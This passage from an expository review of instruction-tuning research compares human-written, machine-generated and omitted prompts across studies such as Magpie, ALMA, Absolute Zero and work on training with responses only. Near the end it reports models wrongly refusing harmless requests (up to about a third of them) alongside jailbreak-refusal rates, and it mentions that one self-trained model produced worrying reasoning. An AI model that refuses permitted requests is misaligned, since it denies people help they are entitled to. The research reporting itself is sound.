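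Mathematics suits unlabeled prompts because a well-posed question has only one correct answer. Someone who understands "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" and can do the arithmetic needs no further information to reach 400. A request for a wedding speech does much less to determine which response is best. A model can use its own idea of a good speech, and training on its own judgments may make it apply that idea more reliably. But if the developer wants something different, the model can't learn that from the request or from its own judgments.

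## What happens when human prompts are replaced or left out

If training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, people may not need to write the prompts. Developers can test this by having a machine write the prompts, or by training a model on responses without prompts. The worse the resulting assistant performs, the more the method depended on human prompts.

### Human prompts compared with Magpie

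Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, built a family of training sets in which models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Ma and colleagues compared several of these sets with human prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which newer models had answered. They trained base models on each set and scored them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench:

| Base model | Training examples | Did the same model answer both sets? | Human prompts | Magpie |
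|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49,052 each | Yes | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200,000 each | Yes | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300,000 each | No | 6.54 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 453,055 human, 300,000 Magpie | No | 6.79 | 6.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 453,055 human, 300,000 Magpie | No | 7.10 | 5.61 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 453,055 human, 300,000 Magpie | No | 6.49 | 6.85 |

In the two cleanest comparisons, the first two, human prompts led by 0.59 and 0.68 points. Filtering may have favored the human prompts in the first, but the lead was no smaller in the second, where Ma and colleagues filtered less strictly, keeping 44% of their data instead of 11%.

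In the other comparisons, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters answered the human prompts, and one with 70 billion answered Magpie's. This may have put the human prompts at a slight disadvantage in these rows. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), the Magpie team had 20 models answer the same prompts and trained five small models on the results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's responses worked better than the 405-billion-parameter model's.

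OLMo-2 is the exception and did better with Magpie. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and the OLMo-2 model trained on human prompts was ahead on the first turn (7.50 to 7.16) but well behind on the second (5.39 to 6.50). The human set contained only opening messages, whereas this Magpie set included follow-ups. Magpie's advantage here may have more to do with training on longer conversations than with who wrote the prompts.

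MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and a version of GPT-4 graded the answers. Ma and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, and the average scores typically varied by about 0.1, much less than the gap in the matched comparisons. But repeating the same questions can't show how the models would do on different ones. The group that collected the LMSYS prompts also created MT-Bench, so the test may resemble those prompts more than it resembles Magpie's.

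Xu and colleagues had ranked the two kinds of data in the opposite order. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B won 14.6% of its matchups against GPT-4 Turbo after training on 652,000 WildChat conversations, and 22.7% after training on 300,000 Magpie examples. The responses differed as well as the prompts, because WildChat's came from older OpenAI models. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2-7B answer the Magpie prompts instead, the win rate fell by about a third, to 15.0%, which is close to the WildChat result. That drop makes it hard to accept their conclusion that Magpie's success depended little on the response model.

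The team's later experiments provide stronger evidence that the source of the responses affects the results. With a fixed set of 100,000 prompts, a small model's win rate ranged from 6.6% when trained on GPT-4's responses to 19.2% when trained on those of Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the automatic judge gave lower scores because GPT-4's answers were shorter. A comparison that changes both the prompts and the response source is therefore poor evidence about prompts, and the matched comparisons deserve more weight than the original Magpie ranking.

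Human prompts were also useful when translated. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the LMSYS prompts into Japanese and had Gemma-2-27B answer them. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this data scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, compared with 3.85 after training on prompts and responses that GPT-4 had written in Japanese. This comparison also changes both the source of the prompts and the model that wrote the responses. The response model mattered again, since the score was 5.05 when the 405-billion-parameter Llama answered the translated prompts. Training on the translated data added little knowledge of Japan. Answers to questions about Japanese history and manners improved mainly when the base model had already been trained on more Japanese text.

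The matched comparisons suggest that human prompts are better than Magpie's, but not that developers need them. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the weakest Magpie set in the table was better training data than the original LMSYS conversations.

### How Magpie obtains prompts from an aligned model

Chat models read a conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model predicts what comes next and produces something a user might type, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" A program then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model answers the question. Because the model samples its words at random, repeating the procedure produces different prompts.

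Xu and colleagues collected three million pairs in this way from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct, at about $0.12 per thousand, and one million from the 70-billion-parameter version, at about $1.10 per thousand. The smaller model took 1.55 hours to write the prompts and 50 hours to answer them. Nobody wrote a prompt or chose a seed, and Xu and colleagues list the human effort as "No".

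However, Meta had already aligned both models. According to Xu and colleagues, the smaller one was aligned on more than ten million examples. Magpie produces good prompts even from models that were trained to reproduce only the responses, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such models retain an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions". If so, Magpie's machine-written prompts partly recover the distribution of human prompts used in the earlier alignment, although few of them need match any particular human prompt.

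Over half of the prompts generated by the larger model ask for information, and the next most common categories are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues find that this mixture fits what users ask for in practice. The model may have learned what people ask from the human prompts used to align it, but it could also have learned this from forums and other web pages. Running the same procedure on a model aligned without human prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

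Magpie's generated data also had gaps. Fewer than 1% of the examples contained a potentially harmful request or response. A Llama model trained on a filtered set of 300,000 examples refused 80% of jailbreak attempts in one test, while the official Llama 3 Instruct refused 93%. The data also included few reasoning problems, and the same model scored 47.9% on GSM8k, compared with 71.7% for the official model.

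Xu and colleagues partly closed the second gap by adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which raised the GSM8k score to 63.1%. To generate the mathematics prompts, they told the model in a few sentences that it was an assistant for mathematics problems. People had to notice and describe what was missing, but didn't have to write the problems. Their contribution counts as supervision under the control test even though no human prompt entered the training set.

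### Generating prompts from seeds

Developers who want to avoid depending on an aligned model can give a base model some seed prompts to imitate, as the first Dromedary's developers did. The choice of seeds can limit what the model writes. Xu and colleagues used the same Llama 3 model to produce 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct, the seed-based method that Dromedary adapted, and 100,000 with Magpie. Most of the Self-Instruct prompts followed the patterns of the seeds. The model trained on the Self-Instruct examples won 7.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 matchups, and the one trained on the Magpie examples won 20.2%.

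*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) used more seeds and took steps to keep the generated prompts varied. It started with the base version of Llama-3-8B, 5,000 prompt-and-response pairs from an open dataset, and 4,000 human ratings of responses. Given three to five of the seed prompts, the base model wrote another. Repeating this produced 100 million different prompts, or 20,000 per seed.

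Common requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, dominated the results. Long or specialized requests, such as medical questions with detailed symptoms and laboratory results, were rare. Yasunaga and colleagues used the base model's internal representation of each prompt to sort the prompts into a million clusters. In each round of training, they picked 50,000 clusters and took one unused prompt from each, so that common kinds of requests wouldn't crowd out the others. The model trained on these prompts received an automatic score of 7.89 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 7.79 for a model trained on a random selection.

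The model then wrote 200 responses to each prompt, and a version of the same base model, trained as a judge on the 4,000 ratings, chose the best. Yasunaga and colleagues retrained the base model on all the responses chosen so far and repeated the process for ten rounds. These were the average scores that GPT-4o gave on five tests:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, shown three examples | 4.00 |
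| After training on the 5,000 seed pairs | 7.94 |
| After ten further rounds with generated prompts | 8.22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's official assistant | 8.25 |

ALMA thus came very close to an assistant that Meta had aligned with millions of human annotations. But about 93% of its improvement over the base model came from the 5,000 seed pairs, before it used any generated prompts. That percentage may exaggerate the seeds' importance, since gains are harder to make near the top of the scale. The seeds were also labeled, so the percentage reflects their responses as well as their prompts, and the experiment doesn't show what 5,000 prompts alone would have achieved.

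Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that good seeds remain essential and that human input probably can't be eliminated entirely. They left it to future research to identify the human examples that are hardest to synthesize and to study safety in more depth. Their total of 9,000 labeled examples is easier to interpret than Dromedary-2's count because the total includes the seeds for all the generated prompts, and there was no separate collection of human prompts to leave out.

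### Questions a model sets for itself

A model may not need seeds if a program can check its answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that set its own programming problems and then solved them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input, and the program's output. The model proposes the first two, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

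The system creates a problem by hiding one of these parts. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. The computer can check all three kinds of answer, so nobody has to supply a label.

The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

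1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one that it solves in seven scores 0.125. The rule therefore favors hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, so the problems it favors change as the model improves.

This training raised the average of the coding and mathematics scores from 40.2 to 50.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialized in programming. The best rival model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6, but it had started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general version too, their model averaged about 46.8, between the 46.3 and 48.6 of two rivals trained on curated mathematics problems. In this fairer comparison, the model's own problems were about as useful as human ones.

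Even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so results with Llama-3.1-8B are a helpful check. Training Llama on problems it set itself raised its average score by 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, so the method works outside the Qwen family. In this case, though, training on curated human problems worked better, raising the average by 4.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues describe the approach as learning "entirely without human intervention". But people wrote the fixed instructions for proposing problems, chose the three kinds of problem, and set the reward. They also supplied one starting program, which returned its input, though the researchers say the model could have started without it. These contributions are tiny compared with a collection of prompts. Most of the human influence probably came through the base model, which had learned to program from code that people wrote.

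As with majority voting, a program must be able to assess the answers, and a model doesn't learn how to treat people by practicing programming. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama version occasionally produced reasoning that worried them, and they called for future training of this kind to take safety into account.

Other researchers have put a few human examples back. The title of the paper on R-Zero, a related system, describes it as learning reasoning "from zero data", while *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which uses 1% to 5% human data. R-Few shows the model a few human examples when it generates questions, and adjusts which questions the model practices on as training proceeds. The paper credits the human examples with preventing drift, and reports that R-Few approached or surpassed systems trained on far larger labeled datasets.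 Its title is similar to the Dromedary paper's, but here "minimal human supervision" includes the examples used to guide the questions. This paper, too, leaves tasks without objectively correct answers for future work.

### Training on responses without prompts

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on LIMA, a set of 1,030 prompts and responses, with every prompt left blank. The model could learn what an assistant's responses look like, but not which request each one answered. The researchers then gave it ordinary requests and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the complete pairs.

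The version of Llama-2-7B trained without prompts won 43.3% of its matchups against the version trained with them, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its earlier training, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Training with prompts worked better, but the models learned to follow instructions fairly well without them.

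Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of how this can work. Let x be a prompt, and let y and y′ be two texts that might follow it. Then

p(y | x) / p(y′ | x) = [p(y) / p(y′)] × [p(x | y) / p(x | y′)].

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two texts are in general, and the second compares how well they fit the prompt. Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe. A base model might assign another request, such as one for a cake recipe, 50 times the probability of the tiramisu recipe, because web pages often contain lists of requests. It might also assign the tiramisu recipe 20 times the probability of an unrelated poem. If training on responses makes every response-like text 500 times more likely relative to another request, the tiramisu recipe becomes 10 times more likely than the request for cake and stays 20 times more likely than the poem. The model then gives the right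 answer without having learned anything new about which answers fit which prompts.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already had this second kind of knowledge by measuring how often a model gave a prompt's own response a higher probability than a response to a different prompt. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the version trained on complete pairs did so 77.4% of the time. These figures may understate how well the models match responses to prompts, because longer texts usually have lower probabilities, so a short wrong response can get a higher probability than a long right one.

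Removing the prompts didn't remove every trace of them. A response that begins "Tiramisu is made by" reveals what someone asked. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses began by rephrasing the request, and removing most of this rephrasing barely changed the result for OLMo. But the remaining text still shows which topics people raised and what a good answer looks like. The researchers also used a separate set of prompts, some of which they wrote themselves, to decide how long to train each model. Those prompts would count under the rule that Perez and colleagues proposed for few-shot learning.

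An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a parallel study with four newer base models and three sets of responses. Human raters judged answers to 805 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave an acceptable answer 5% of the time before training, 97% after training on only the responses from the Alpaca dataset, and 99% after training on Alpaca's prompts and responses together. The gap was wider with the Dolly dataset, at 87% without prompts and 96% with them.

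An and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on 1,000 passages from news articles, which nobody had written in answer to a prompt. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for a model trained on LIMA's responses. This is better evidence that a model can learn to answer requests from text that carries no traces of prompts. However, GPT-4o first rewrote the passages in the friendly tone of an assistant, so part of the style came from an aligned model.

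These results don't mean that Dromedary-2 could have done without its prompts. Hewitt and colleagues could discard the prompts because they had 1,030 finished responses. Self-alignment starts without responses, so it needs the prompts. Each method still used either human prompts or human responses, so their success doesn't show that a developer could leave out both.

### Training on a single kind of request

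Hewitt and colleagues also kept the prompts but made them very narrow. They trained models on one task at a time and tested them on general requests:

| Training task | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Writing short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Writing poems from titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
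| Writing recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Listing the moves of chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poetry could thus respond sensibly to many requests for other kinds of text. Models trained on chess games were the exception and answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because most chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the response very predictable.

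The other win rates are far below the 43.3% that Llama achieved when trained on LIMA's varied responses without prompts. A broad set of responses was more useful here than a narrow set of prompt-response pairs. The narrowly trained models could also give relevant but wrong answers. When asked how the American states got their names, one said Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

The prompts did influence where the models applied what they had learned. The model trained on school mathematics used its training style, including a special notation for calculations, on questions that closely resembled its training prompts. On most other questions it wrote ordinary prose, and the only trace of the training format was four hash signs and a number at the end. This supports the earlier argument that prompts determine where training applies, although here nobody had specified the boundary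 and the training included no general requests.

Hewitt and colleagues then replaced training with three handwritten rules that adjusted the base model's word probabilities. The first made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, the second raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words and symbols, and the third discouraged repetition. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its matchups with these rules, slightly more than after training on school mathematics, so very little has to change for a base model to start answering requests. Removing any one rule reduced the figure to between 10.4% and 16.3%. However, the researchers had tuned the rules on their separate set of prompts, so this method also used human prompts outside training.

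### Constraints, refusals and rare requests

Prompts mattered more when a request contained detailed requirements. An and colleagues tested models on 500 instructions that could be broken down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the requirements before training, 69% after training on responses alone, and 77% after training on complete prompt-response pairs. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained without prompts gave the right kind of answer but missed details it could get only from the prompt's wording, putting the keywords before the questions and separating them with commas.

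To test refusals, An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals of unsafe requests to 1,000 ordinary responses. They trained models with and without the corresponding prompts, then measured how often each model refused unsafe requests and harmless ones with similar wording, which it should have answered. With 500 refusals, some of the results were:

| Base model and source of ordinary responses | Unsafe requests refused, trained with prompts | Unsafe requests refused, trained without | Harmless requests refused, trained with prompts | Harmless requests refused, trained without |
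|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 92% | 88% | 28% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 91% | 62% | 34% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 77% | 85% | 13% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 89% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, LIMA | 69% | 41% | 9% | 4% |

An and colleagues rightly emphasize a remarkable result, that models can learn to reject unsafe requests without seeing any during this training. But they also describe the refusal rates as approaching those of ordinary training, which fits Gemma-2-9B with Alpaca much better than Mistral. The models trained with prompts refused more unsafe requests in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama with LIMA's responses, where the model trained without prompts also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the one trained with prompts.

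The refusals contained clues about the missing prompts. One included the phrase "violent or harmful actions towards animals", which indicated roughly what the person had asked. A bare "I can't help with that" would contain much less information, and training on such refusals without prompts might produce worse results.

Responses alone can teach a model a tone. The Llama model trained on news passages wrote concisely, as the passages did. But an assistant may need to be brief with one user and gentle with another, and responses without their prompts don't show which request called for which tone. Similarly, a model trained without prompts can learn that stating a medical dose and withholding one are both acceptable, but it has to rely on what it learned from web pages to decide who should get which answer.

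Average scores on most of these tests also poorly measure how models handle rare requests. If one kind of request makes up 1% of a test, a model that fails on all of them loses at most one percentage point. The prompts generated for ALMA had the same weakness before clustering, because they included unusual requests but too few to affect a random selection much. Developers who replace human prompts may therefore see little change in a model's overall score while the model gets less training on the requests for which they most need to specify how it should behave.
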